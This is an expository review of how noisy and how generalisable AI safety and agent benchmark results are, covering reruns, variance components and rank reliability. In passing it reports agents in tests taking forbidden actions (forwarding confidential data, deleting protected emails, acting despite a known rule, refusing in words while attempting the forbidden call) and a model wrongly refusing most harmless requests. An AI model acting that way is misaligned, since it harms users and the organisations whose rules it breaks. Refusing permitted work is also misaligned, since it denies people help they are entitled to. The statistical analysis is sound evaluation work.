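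Much of this disagreement arises because Wang and Messing repeated different things. Wang had the models answer each question again. For the safety data, Messing had the judges rescore 141 fixed answers and did not rerun the tested models. Messing's figures are therefore good evidence against asking the same judge eight times, but they provide no evidence about rerunning the models.

Messing reran models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from Messing's recommended allocation, which used more questions and then more wordings. At a fixed budget, three runs per question allow only a third as many questions. If the extra runs added no information, the error would be √3, or about 1.7, times as large, so they evidently added very little.

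But Messing was estimating the accuracy of one model on MMLU. About 80% of the variance came from some questions being harder than others, and most of that cancels in a gap between two models that answer the same questions. Only 10.5% came from particular models doing better or worse on particular questions. Messing's advice therefore doesn't carry over directly to safety gaps, where Wang's split of the variance is more relevant. Wang also worked with benchmarks of a fixed size, where running the models again is the only way to get more data.

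A pilot for the agent benchmark *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) shows that the type of task also matters. The benchmark tests AI agents in simulated email, calendar, document, file and chat services. An agent acts unsafely if, for example, it forwards confidential data or deletes protected emails. A program compares the databases before and after each run, so there is no noise from a judge. In the pilot, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each of 40 tasks 30 times.

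Li and colleagues drew ten runs per task, split them into two halves of five and correlated the tasks' scores in the two halves. They then used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of all ten runs together, which was 0.84 for unsafe actions and 0.93 for task success. (This reliability is the share of the variance between tasks that reflects lasting differences between them, so it doesn't describe how well the benchmark ranks models.) If one run has reliability r, then k runs have reliability

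kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

A reliability of 0.84 implies a reliability of 0.35 for a single run. Differences between reruns therefore account for about 65% of the variance in unsafe actions when each task is run once. For task success the share is about 42%, so the safety measure is noisier. Li and colleagues cite the 0.84 to justify five runs per task in their main experiment, but the reliability of five runs is about 0.73.

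These shares let us compare how much extra runs would reduce the variance in each study. If rerunning causes a share s of the variance, averaging five runs per prompt leaves 1 − s + s/5 of it.

| What the evaluator measures | Share of variance from rerunning | Standard error with five runs, relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two closely related models, SWE-bench Verified | 97% | 47% |
| Gap between two models, MATH500 | typically over 80% | under 60% |
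| One agent's unsafe actions, ClawsBench | 65% | 69% |
| One small model's unsafe rate, Larsen's prompts | at most 24% | at least 90% |

Using five times as many prompts instead would reduce the standard error to 45% of its original value in every row, which for closely related models is hardly better than five runs. For Larsen's prompts, extra runs barely improve the estimate of one model's unsafe rate. ClawsBench is in between. Each new task there needs simulated inboxes and its own scoring program, so by the allocation formula given earlier, adding runs can easily be a better use of resources than adding tasks.

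Repeated runs can't make up for a small number of tasks, however. Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 23% of runs across 24 safety tasks, each run five times, with a 95% interval from 8% to 40%. If its runs are as noisy as those in the pilot, even unlimited runs of each task would narrow that interval by only about 15%.

None of these studies breaks down the noise in the safety gap between two models on the same harmful prompts into components. Evaluators would need that breakdown to plan a test for interaction. They could calculate it from Larsen's published data, because all four models answered the same 876 prompts 20 times.

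## Experiments with many prompts in each cell

One large recent experiment has hundreds of different prompts in each cell instead of repeated runs, and it shows clearly that safety gaps vary between families. Other experiments have thousands of answers but only a few independent tasks per family, so their results are harder to interpret.

### Six models, four benchmarks, four deployments

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, revised in October 2026, Gringras tested Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 2,617 prompts. Of these, 800 came from BBQ and 817 from TruthfulQA. Another 500 tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. The last 500 tested refusals, with 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones it should refuse.

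Each model received every prompt in four deployments:

- **Direct:** a single call to the model.
- **ReAct:** the model can reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- **Critic:** a second call reviews the first answer.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each without seeing the original, and then combines the answers.

The repeats in this design are different prompts. Each model answered each prompt once per deployment, at a temperature of zero except for GPT-5.2, which doesn't allow that setting. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. Gringras calculated intervals by resampling whole prompts, which suits claims about new prompts of the same kind.

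The table shows how map-reduce changed the share of safe answers compared with a direct call, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Change in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −19.3 | −20.5 to −18.1 |
| BBQ | −8.3 | −9.2 to −7.5 |
| Sycophancy | +0.2 | −1.5 to +2.1 |
| Refusals | +6.7 | +5.0 to +8.4 |

The effects on TruthfulQA and refusals differ by 26 points. Gringras gives no interval for that difference, but the two benchmarks have separate prompts, so the published intervals imply a standard error of about 1.2 points.

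But the causes may have little to do with safety. BBQ and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests, and the sub-questions usually left out the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 of the questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. The gain on refusals depends on the mix of prompts. Three quarters of the requests are harmless, so a model that refuses less often will tend to score higher. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of the harmful requests in a direct call but only 83.2% under map-reduce.

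### Opposite shifts on the same questions

Map-reduce hardly changed the average sycophancy score, but it changed individual models' scores a lot. The table shows the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion. It leaves out Gemini for a reason explained below.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
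| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus leads Llama 4 by 38.0 points in a direct call and by 2.4 under map-reduce. Gringras rejects the hypothesis that the deployments affect all the models equally, but gives no interval for this 35.6-point change in the gap. If we treat the answers as independent, the change has a standard error of 3.9 points and a 95% interval of about 28 to 43. Because the two models' scores moved in opposite directions, no change of scale can make their shifts equal.

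Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinion for 50.4% of the prompts, compared with 25.8% for Llama 4. Both models agreed with the user more often when their sub-questions included these details. But DeepSeek's sub-questions included them most often, for 58.0% of the prompts, and its score fell by only 4.2 points. These details are therefore at most part of the explanation.

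The form of the question can also change which model looks better. On 70 sycophancy questions in multiple-choice form, GPT-5.2 resisted in 57.1% of answers and Opus in 42.1%. When the models wrote their own answers, Opus resisted in 75.0% and GPT-5.2 in 60.0%. The gap changes by 30 points, with a standard error of about 11 if we count each question once. This is good evidence that the gap changed, but it is less certain that the lead switched, because each 15-point lead is only about two standard errors from zero. The scoring also differed, since a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the written ones.

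### How 1.9% becomes 58.8%

Gringras divides the variance of the individual answers, each scored 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, among the factors in the experiment.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model by benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Deployment by benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model by deployment | 0.5% |
| Deployment | 0.5% |
| Differences within a cell | 77.6% |

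The second row is the interaction that makes safety gaps vary between benchmarks. Its 1.9% share of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, because single yes-or-no answers have a large variance. About 74% of all answers were safe, so that variance is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.19, and 1.9% of it is 0.0037, whose square root is 0.06. By the same calculation, the model effect has a standard deviation of about 5 points. After allowing for some benchmarks being harder for every model, the choice of benchmark therefore affects the share of safe answers about as much as the choice of model.

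A second analysis in the same paper starts from the averages of 80 cells (five models, four benchmarks and four deployments) instead of single answers. In this analysis, the model-by-benchmark interaction accounts for about 58.8% of the random variance. We can explain most of the change from the first analysis by removing rows from the table above.

| What the total includes | Share due to model by benchmark |
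|---|---|
| All rows | 1.9% |
| All rows except differences within a cell | 9% |
| As above, and without the benchmark effect | 32% |
| Gringras's analysis of cell averages | 58.8% |

Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes nearly all the variation within a cell. The total used to calculate the 58.8% must also exclude the benchmark effect, because the interaction could hardly exceed 9% of a total that included it. The remaining increase probably comes from how the second analysis treats the model effect. Some models have higher averages partly because these four benchmarks happen to suit them, and the second analysis counts that part as interaction. It also drops Gemini, one of the strongest models. Neither percentage is wrong, but 1.9% is relevant to predicting a single answer, while 58.8% is more relevant to someone comparing cells in a table.

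The interaction is far too large to be noise. Gringras reports an F ratio of 104, calculated as if all the answers were independent, although each model answered each prompt in four deployments. Even in the worst case, where the four answers were always identical, correcting for this would divide the ratio by four, leaving about 26.

Some of the interaction is a ceiling effect. In direct calls, 90.8% of BBQ answers were safe and the models differed by at most 6.6 points, compared with 31 to 38 points on the other benchmarks. But a ceiling can't explain why the better model changes from one benchmark to another. GPT-5.2 beat Llama 4 by 31.5 points on sycophancy. On refusals, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 57.1% of the harmless requests, so it can't have handled more than about 57% of all the prompts correctly. The published totals imply that Llama 4 handled about 82% correctly. Both leads are many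 standard errors from zero, so the sign of the gap clearly changes, although many people would call GPT-5.2's errors on refusals unhelpful rather than unsafe.

### A coefficient somewhere between 0 and 0.88

If gaps vary this much, a model's average over the four benchmarks may say little about its average over four others. The generalizability coefficient G measures how far the average can be trusted. It is the share of the variance in the models' observed averages that reflects lasting differences between them:

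G = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model×benchmark)/4 + σ²(model×deployment)/4 + σ²(rest)/16).

The divisors are the number of benchmarks, the number of deployments, and the number of combinations of the two. Gringras estimates σ²(model) at 0.00069 and G at 0.251. The observed averages therefore have a variance of 0.00069/0.251 = 0.0027, or a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Only a quarter of that variance should persist with new benchmarks and new deployments.

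The 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879. G is roughly the correlation we would expect between the models' averages in this study and in a similar study with new benchmarks and deployments. If the averages are normally distributed, we can convert G into the probability that the better of two models in the first study is also better in the second.

| G | Chance that the same model leads again |
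|---|---|
| 0.000 | 50% |
| 0.251 | 58% |
| 0.879 | 84% |

The data are therefore compatible with a composite score that is no better than a coin toss and with one that is right five times out of six. Gringras concludes that the interval is too wide to justify using one composite score to decide whether to release a model, but that it doesn't prove the reliability is zero.

The estimate of G is so uncertain, despite sixty thousand answers, because the analysis has only five models. The bootstrap draws five models at random with replacement, and about a third of the draws leave out Opus. Opus gave safe answers 80.5% of the time across all its cells, while the other four models ranged from 66.8% to 70.5%. Without Opus, the averages differ little, so G is usually near zero. More prompts would hardly narrow the interval. More benchmarks and deployments would raise G itself, and Gringras estimates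 it at 0.51 for twelve benchmarks and eight deployments.

### A cell answered by the wrong model

In an earlier version of the study, the coefficient was exactly zero. On the February 2026 project page, which reported 62,808 observations, Gringras interpreted this to mean that safety rankings "reverse completely" across benchmarks. That claim was too strong even for those data. A coefficient of zero means that the averages give no information about lasting differences between models. If rankings reversed completely, the order on one benchmark would reliably predict the opposite order on another.

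It later turned out that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, had answered all 2,000 of the sycophancy prompts meant for Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras removed those answers, along with 696 other records, most of them empty answers. The balanced analysis needs data in every cell, so it had to exclude Gemini 3 Pro entirely, and the coefficient rose to 0.251.

| Data | G | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before any exclusions | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
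| Five models, all four benchmarks | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| Six models, by a method that allows a missing cell | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |

The overall share of safe answers was 70.7% on the February page and is about 74% in the revised data. If little else changed, nearly all the removed answers must have been scored as unsafe. A model that gave safe answers about 90% of the time on three benchmarks would then have appeared to fail almost completely on the fourth. A single mislabelled cell out of 24 could easily have produced much of the interaction that reduced the coefficient to zero.

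Checking which model the provider's software reports for each answer would have revealed this mistake, but adding prompts could not have, because all 500 prompts in the cell went to the wrong model in every deployment. The intervals before and after the correction overlap almost entirely, so a reader who had looked at the interval instead of the estimate would have had little reason to change their mind.

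### Seven scenarios in each domain

Some experiments have far fewer independent prompts than their totals suggest. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, studied whether models that refuse in words also refrain from acting. They gave six models simulated tools in six domains, including medicine, finance and law. A program recorded whether the model attempted a forbidden call, such as fetching patient records. Even with a system prompt that stressed safety, models refused in their text but attempted the forbidden action in 219 cases.

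Each domain had seven scenarios designed to provoke a violation. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each scenario with three system prompts, two wordings, three levels of monitoring and three repeats. Together with some harmless control scenarios, this gave 17,420 usable results. Changing the system prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and by 57 in the most affected.

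For GPT-5.2, the experiment found effects of opposite sign in different domains. If this result held up, it would be the kind of interaction that matters most to users. But the study's intervals are for single rates, and its planned tests pool all the scenarios and runs before comparing conditions. Neither gives an interval for the difference between the effects in two domains.

Within one domain, each system prompt has 126 results per model. If these were independent and the rate was near 50%, the effect of switching prompts would have a standard error of 6.3 points, and the difference in that effect between two domains would have one of 8.9. But the results come from only seven scenarios. If the true effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is at least 30/√7 = 11.3 points for one domain and 16 for the difference between two. A 20-point difference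 between domains would then be at most 1.2 standard errors, which is unremarkable, although it would look significant at 2.2 if the results were treated as independent. The seven scenarios also need to resemble the real requests in that domain, and a calculation can't guarantee that they do.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, come closest to giving the intervals needed to support a claim that gaps vary. They wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an AI agent is about to take an action, such as uploading a file. The situations in each pair differ only in one fact, which determines whether the action is allowed or forbidden. There are 75 pairs for each of four kinds of fact: whether someone authorised the action, whether a rule permits it, what effect it would have, and whether it falls within the agreed scope.

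Chen and colleagues tested six models on these pairs in several ways. In one, the model only judged whether the action was safe. In another, it chose its own next action. In each case, they measured how much the fact changed the response. A model scores 100 points if it always blocks forbidden actions and never blocks allowed ones, and zero if it ignores the fact. They ran each situation eight times for judgments and three times for actions, but calculated the intervals by resampling whole pairs.

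The table shows how many points a model's sensitivity dropped when it had to act instead of judge, with 95% intervals.

| Kind of fact | Mistral Small 3.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | 18.9 (11.7 to 26.9) | 23.7 (16.3 to 31.6) |
| Rule | 8.0 (2.4 to 14.2) | 82.6 (74.7 to 89.7) |
| Effect | 28.4 (19.3 to 37.9) | 52.6 (44.8 to 60.8) |
| Scope | 9.7 (4.2 to 15.8) | 9.3 (3.3 to 15.8) |

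The models are alike on scope and similar on authorisation, but very different on rules. DeepSeek nearly always identified that a rule forbade the action, but usually took it anyway. Its drops on rules and scope differ by 73 points. The paper doesn't give an interval for that difference, but the two kinds of fact have separate pairs, so the published intervals imply a range of roughly 64 to 83 points.

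In a follow-up experiment, Chen and colleagues did report intervals for differences between gaps. They varied whether the model could choose other actions or only accept or stop, and whether the prompt called the decision a checkpoint. They calculated how much the effect of restricting the choice depended on the checkpoint wording. This interaction was +28.0 points for Mistral (22.8 to 33.4) and −24.1 for DeepSeek (−27.9 to −20.4). A test of whether all six models have the same interaction gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁷³. Many pairs came from shared templates, but resampling whole template families instead of pairs hardly changed the result.

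One published interval is too narrow. Facts about an action's effect changed none of GLM-4.7 Flash's choices in the 75 pairs, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0.0 to 0.0, but such facts might change its choices in a few other pairs.

### Failures in four tasks out of 27

Even with correct intervals, the average gap in a family may differ greatly from the gap on almost every task in it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested agents in simulated companies, where they had to look up whether a request was permitted. One part of the study compared two versions of 27 matched tasks. In one version, the records showed that the action was not permitted, and in the other, the records that would settle the matter were missing. Six models attempted each version of each task three times.

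The agents took the restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records contained evidence against it and in 10.3% when the records were missing. The gap is 6.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 13.0 based on resampling whole tasks. Treating the 1,458 runs as independent would give an interval of about 4.3 to 9.3, less than half as wide.

| Task | Records against the action | Records missing |
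|---|---|---|
| Total of data sent abroad | 2 of 18 runs | 26 of 36 |
| Count under a revised policy | 2 of 18 | 14 of 36 |
| Batches of safety records | 0 of 18 | 11 of 36 |
| Withdrawn consent | 1 of 18 | 10 of 36 |
| The other 23 tasks | 12 of 414 | 39 of 828 |

Four tasks account for 61 of the 100 failures with missing records. Without them the gap is 1.8 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.3. Zhao and Lin picked these tasks after seeing the results, and leaving out the worst tasks would shrink the gap even if all tasks were alike. But by chance alone, the worst four tasks would have had only about 26 of the failures. All four concern privacy, and each requires a complete count or the consent of every person involved. That suggests a specific weakness with incomplete totals and lists, but four tasks are too few to establish it.

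A comparison between models in the main benchmark depends on even fewer tasks. GPT 6 Astra took a prohibited action in 5 of 561 runs, all five in the category where the requester supplies the only evidence. It had 24 runs in that category, where Gemini 4 had no unsafe runs. Elsewhere Gemini 4 had ten unsafe runs and GPT 6 Astra had none, so the safety gap seems to change sign between categories. If the 24 runs were independent, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.05 for the difference in that category. But GPT 6 Astra's five failures come from repeated runs of two of the eight situations, and counting situations instead of runs gives a p-value of 0.5.

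### Sixty families of about five tasks

Dividing a benchmark into many small families makes the results look more varied than they are. In *EpiSEM-Bench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested agents with missing evidence, using 300 tasks in 60 families. Each family has three to seven tasks that share a safety rule. The family averages range from 0 to 100%, which overstates how much the agents' safety differs between families.

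Chance can easily produce this range. Suppose an agent independently has a 50% chance of failing each task, so the families do not truly differ. In a family of five tasks, it has a 1/32 chance of failing none and the same chance of failing all five. Among 60 such families, there is a 72% chance that at least one has a 0% failure rate and at least one has a 100% failure rate.

The standard deviation of the family averages is more informative than the range, but it needs correcting for noise. With five tasks per family and a true rate of 50%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of √(0.25/5), or 22.4 points. If the observed standard deviation were 30 points, the true one would be about √(30² − 22.4²) = 20 points. Gaps between models are noisier. If two models have a true rate of 50% and fail independently, the gap in one family has a standard error of 32 points, and the difference between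 two families' gaps has a standard error of 45 points.

The way a benchmark counts failures can add further spread. In one of Zhang and colleagues' measures, a task counts as failed if the agent ever takes the prohibited action when important facts are missing. They try different combinations of missing facts until the agent fails or they have tried every combination. A task with two important facts has three combinations, and one with seven has 127. If an agent failed 5% of the time whatever was missing, and each attempt was independent, it would have a 14% chance of failing the first task and would almost certainly fail the second. Zhang and colleagues also report the average share of combinations that lead to a failure, which depends much less on the number of combinations.

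## Re-analyses of existing leaderboards

Researchers planned most of the experiments above so that every cell had a score. Public leaderboards grow as evaluators add results, so many cells are empty and few have repeats. But leaderboards cover far more models than a single experiment can test, and an analyst can still estimate some variance components from them.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) analyses 30,859 runs of AI agents on 22 benchmarks, including 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In each run, a model attempts one task through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions. The leaderboard includes 54 models (counting each reasoning setting separately), but only 182 of the 486 model-by-benchmark cells contain any runs. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on just one benchmark.

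### Variance components from an incomplete table

For a single benchmark, Hardy and colleagues model the log-odds that an agent solves a task as

overall mean + task + model + scaffold + task×model + task×scaffold + model×scaffold.

Each term after the mean is a draw from a normal distribution with its own variance. A pooled version for all nine benchmarks adds a benchmark effect and the interactions of benchmarks with models, scaffolds and model–scaffold pairs.

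The pooled version can estimate the model-by-benchmark interaction because different tasks in a benchmark act as repeats. Leaving scaffolds aside, any two results from one model share the model effect, and they also share the interaction if they come from the same benchmark. The covariance between results on the same benchmark minus the covariance between results on different benchmarks is therefore σ²(model×benchmark). The calculation needs models that appear on several benchmarks, and nine of the 54 appear on all of them.

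The estimated standard deviation is 0.78 log-odds for the lasting differences between models and 0.52 for the model-by-benchmark interaction. If both figures are right, the better of two models on one benchmark would also be better on another about 74% of the time, given unlimited tasks and scaffolds. The 95% interval for the interaction runs from 0.12 to 0.80, which corresponds to 93% down to 66% of the time. A Bayesian interval of this kind for a standard deviation always excludes zero, so the fact that this one does isn't evidence of an interaction.

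### Ranking models and ranking systems

The generalizability coefficient for ranking models on one benchmark, with T tasks and S scaffolds, is

G = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model×task)/T + σ²(model×scaffold)/S + σ²(rest)/(TS)).

Task and scaffold effects are absent because they shift all models equally. With unlimited tasks, the terms containing T disappear and G reaches a ceiling of

σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model×scaffold)/S).

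A company buying a finished agent cares about the whole system, meaning one model in one scaffold. For that buyer, the scaffold effect and the model-by-scaffold interaction count as real differences instead of error. All the remaining error is divided by the number of tasks, so G is much higher.

| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
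| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
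| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Adding unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient for models (G) by at most 0.097, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline. Adding scaffolds would often raise it more. Each benchmark has two or three scaffolds, but the published variance shares match these coefficients only if the number of scaffolds (S) is 1, so the coefficients apparently describe rankings from a single scaffold. On GAIA, averaging over a second, similar scaffold would raise G from 0.32 to about 0.5.

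More benchmarks also help when the claim is about agents in general, because the model-by-benchmark interaction then counts as error, as it does in *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected G from about 0.44 to 0.75.

Hardy and colleagues also compared their estimated model effects with four outside leaderboards. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for plain average scores. Each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, and the 95% intervals for all four improvements included zero.

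### Cells that nobody reran

Evaluators rarely ran the same model on the same task in the same scaffold more than once. Hardy and colleagues therefore say they can't separate execution noise from the highest-order interaction, in which a model does unusually well or badly on a particular task in a particular scaffold. This is the same problem that single-score tables have, but at the level of individual tasks.

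Leaving the interaction and run-to-run noise unseparated doesn't harm the coefficients, because the formula needs only their sum. Both are errors in a ranking meant to hold for new tasks and scaffolds, and both are divided by TS, the number of tasks times the number of scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues checked this by adding a separate term for the interaction, and the coefficients hardly changed. An evaluator deciding whether to rerun old tasks would still need to know the two parts separately.

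### What carries over to safety

These results all measure whether agents succeed at tasks, so the figures may not apply to safety. The algebra still applies, so if a safety ranking depends on the scaffold, running more prompts in the same scaffold can't remove that dependence. A safety evaluation would also need terms for judges, including one for judges that treat particular models differently.

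The assumption that benchmarks are interchangeable is harder to transfer to safety. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety benchmarks cover different kinds of harm instead of one underlying competence. The pooled analysis assumes that models' underlying scores have the same correlation for every pair of benchmarks, equal to σ²(model)/(σ²(model) + σ²(model×benchmark)). This formula can't give a negative value, but the correlation is clearly negative for some pairs of safety benchmarks.

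### One answer per prompt from 192 models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from educational testing to study eight safety benchmarks. The four authors, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, sent 5,255 prompts to up to 192 models and collected one answer per model and prompt at a temperature of zero.

Item response theory gives each model an ability θ, and each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability that the model gives the answer the benchmark rewards is

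P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The gap between models A and B on a prompt, in log-odds, is a(θ_A − θ_B), where a is the prompt's discrimination and θ is a model's ability. If the abilities differ by 1, the gap is 1 when a is 1 and 3 when a is 3. This is an interaction with a product pattern, like those in Tukey's and Mandel's tests. Discriminations varied about tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks, and likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discriminations on all of them.

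One answer per cell is enough to estimate a prompt's discrimination because the analyst can compare many models. Discrimination is high if the models that refuse most other harmful prompts nearly always refuse this one and the rest nearly always comply. One model's isolated quirk on one prompt still can't be distinguished from chance. But Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a structured interaction predicts answers in cells left out of the fit, so an analyst can test it on those cells without repeated trials.

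The method assumes that each prompt measures only one ability and that the S-shaped curve is roughly right. It also assumes that a model's answers to different prompts are independent once its ability is known, which near-duplicate prompts violate. The models should also be independent of one another, but 36 of the 192 are Qwen models, and two other entries appear to be the same model under different names.

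Even with this many models, the estimates are unreliable without priors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half and used the first half to pick the 25 most discriminating HarmBench prompts. In the second half, those prompts kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination without priors, and 76% with them.

### Correlated gaps and three factors

The next step uses the 134 models with a valid score on every prompt. Each model gets one ability score per benchmark, so the single-score table has 134 rows and eight columns. The correlation between two columns shows how often the leader changes. The last column of the table below assumes that abilities are normally distributed.

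| Benchmarks | Correlation | Chance that the same model leads on both |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (both harmful requests) | 0.89 | 85% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) and Health-ORSC (health questions) | 0.58 | 70% |
| AHB (harmful requests in unusual styles) and TruthfulQA | −0.56 | 31% |
| HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, and OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) | −0.77 to −0.67 | 22–27% |

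Run-to-run noise is too small to explain these patterns. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers again, the typical model's score changed on 2.8% of prompts in Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests, and on 25% in TruthfulQA. If the changes are independent, the standard error of the overall score is about 0.4 points for Do-Not-Answer and 1.2 points for TruthfulQA.

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could produce such correlations. One factor explains 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues name the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The gap between two models on a benchmark is the sum of the differences in their factor scores, weighted by that benchmark's weight for each factor. A model that is stricter than another but otherwise similar will lead on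 HarmBench and trail on OR-Bench-Hard. That change of sign is predictable, unlike the independent interactions in the pooled agent analysis. The remaining 23% of the variance combines interactions specific to one benchmark and estimation error.

Averaging the benchmarks hides this structure. The mean pairwise correlation among the eight is only 0.10. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.47 for an average of eight such benchmarks and 0.31 for four. Gringras estimated 0.25 with four benchmarks, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out agreement by chance. Reversing the scores on OR-Bench-Hard raises the mean correlation among it, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench from −0.18 to 0.78, but refusing harmless requests then raises a model's average across the three.

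### Factors that match the scoring methods

The factor names may be partly misleading, because the three groups of benchmarks also differ in how their answers are scored.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Classifier or text-similarity model |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

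AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, like HarmBench, test whether models refuse harmful requests, but neither belongs to the refusal factor. Do-Not-Answer shares a different factor with TruthfulQA, and that factor is almost uncorrelated (0.01) with refusal strictness. Differences in scoring could explain this at least as well as differences in behaviour. An evaluator could test this by rescoring the stored answers to all eight benchmarks with the same judge. The trade-off between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard is more convincing, because a language model judges both.

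The number of factors is also uncertain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a second statistical model directly to the individual answers, allowing each prompt to depend on several abilities, and measured how well it predicted the answers of AI models left out of the fit. Adding a second ability improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. Another criterion, which penalises extra parameters, was best with two abilities. They conclude that at least two abilities are well supported and that the third is less certain.

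### Fifty-seven subjects and three kinds of unit

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses a complete table with many repeats. The data are published results for 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 answers per model.

The re-analysis compares each pair of models with a t-test and converts the results into an interval for each model's rank. If three of the 15 models are significantly better than a given model and nine are significantly worse, its rank is between 4 and 6. The average gap between two models is the same in every version of the test, but its standard error depends on what counts as one unit.

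| Unit | Number | What the result generalises to | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 570,000 | Only this set of data | Models clearly separated |
| One wording | 100 | New wordings of the same questions | Much the same |
| One subject | 57 | New subjects with new questions | Intervals overlap, and three models could be fourth |

Using only 57 of the wordings hardly changed the second result, so the intervals for subjects aren't wider because there are fewer subjects than wordings. Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that rankings vary substantially between subjects.

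But some of that variation comes from the questions. Suppose the gap between two models on each question, averaged over wordings, has a standard deviation of 40 points across questions. With 100 questions per subject, the subject gaps will then have a standard deviation of 4 points even if there is no interaction. In that case, the standard error of the average gap is 0.53 points whether the analyst uses 57 subjects or 5,700 questions as units. If the true gaps also vary between subjects by 4 points, the standard error is 0.75 with subjects as units but still about 0.53 with questions. Comparing the two analyses would isolate the interaction. Neuhof and Benjamini don't report the analysis by question, although they have the data to do so.

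They also rank the models within single subjects. The tests separate several groups of models in clinical knowledge, but nearly all the models are indistinguishable in virology. This suggests an interaction but doesn't establish one, because a significant gap and a non-significant one may be similar in size.

One analysis drops 27 subjects on which the models look alike, including virology, and ranks the models on the other 30. It splits the permitted error rate between selecting the subjects and ranking the models to keep the rank intervals valid. The average gap between models will still tend to be larger on the remaining subjects than on MMLU as a whole, because those subjects were chosen for separating the models.

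### Unequal coverage and the weight of priors

Models on the agent leaderboard were not randomly assigned to scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues note that teams often develop a scaffold together with the benchmark it runs on, and they rule out causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another. Cost also affects which model-scaffold combinations evaluators run.

Selective reporting can distort a leaderboard further. Suppose a developer tests a model on nine benchmarks but publishes only the three where it does best compared with other models. If the model-by-benchmark interaction has a standard deviation of 0.52 log-odds, those three results will overstate the model's average by about 0.52 log-odds, enough to make a success rate of 50% look like 63%. Pooling data across benchmarks doesn't correct for this.

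Where the data are sparse, the priors also affect the coefficients. Hardy and colleagues published variance shares from an ordinary logistic mixed model, which has no priors. Putting those shares into the formula for G, with one scaffold, gives the last column below.

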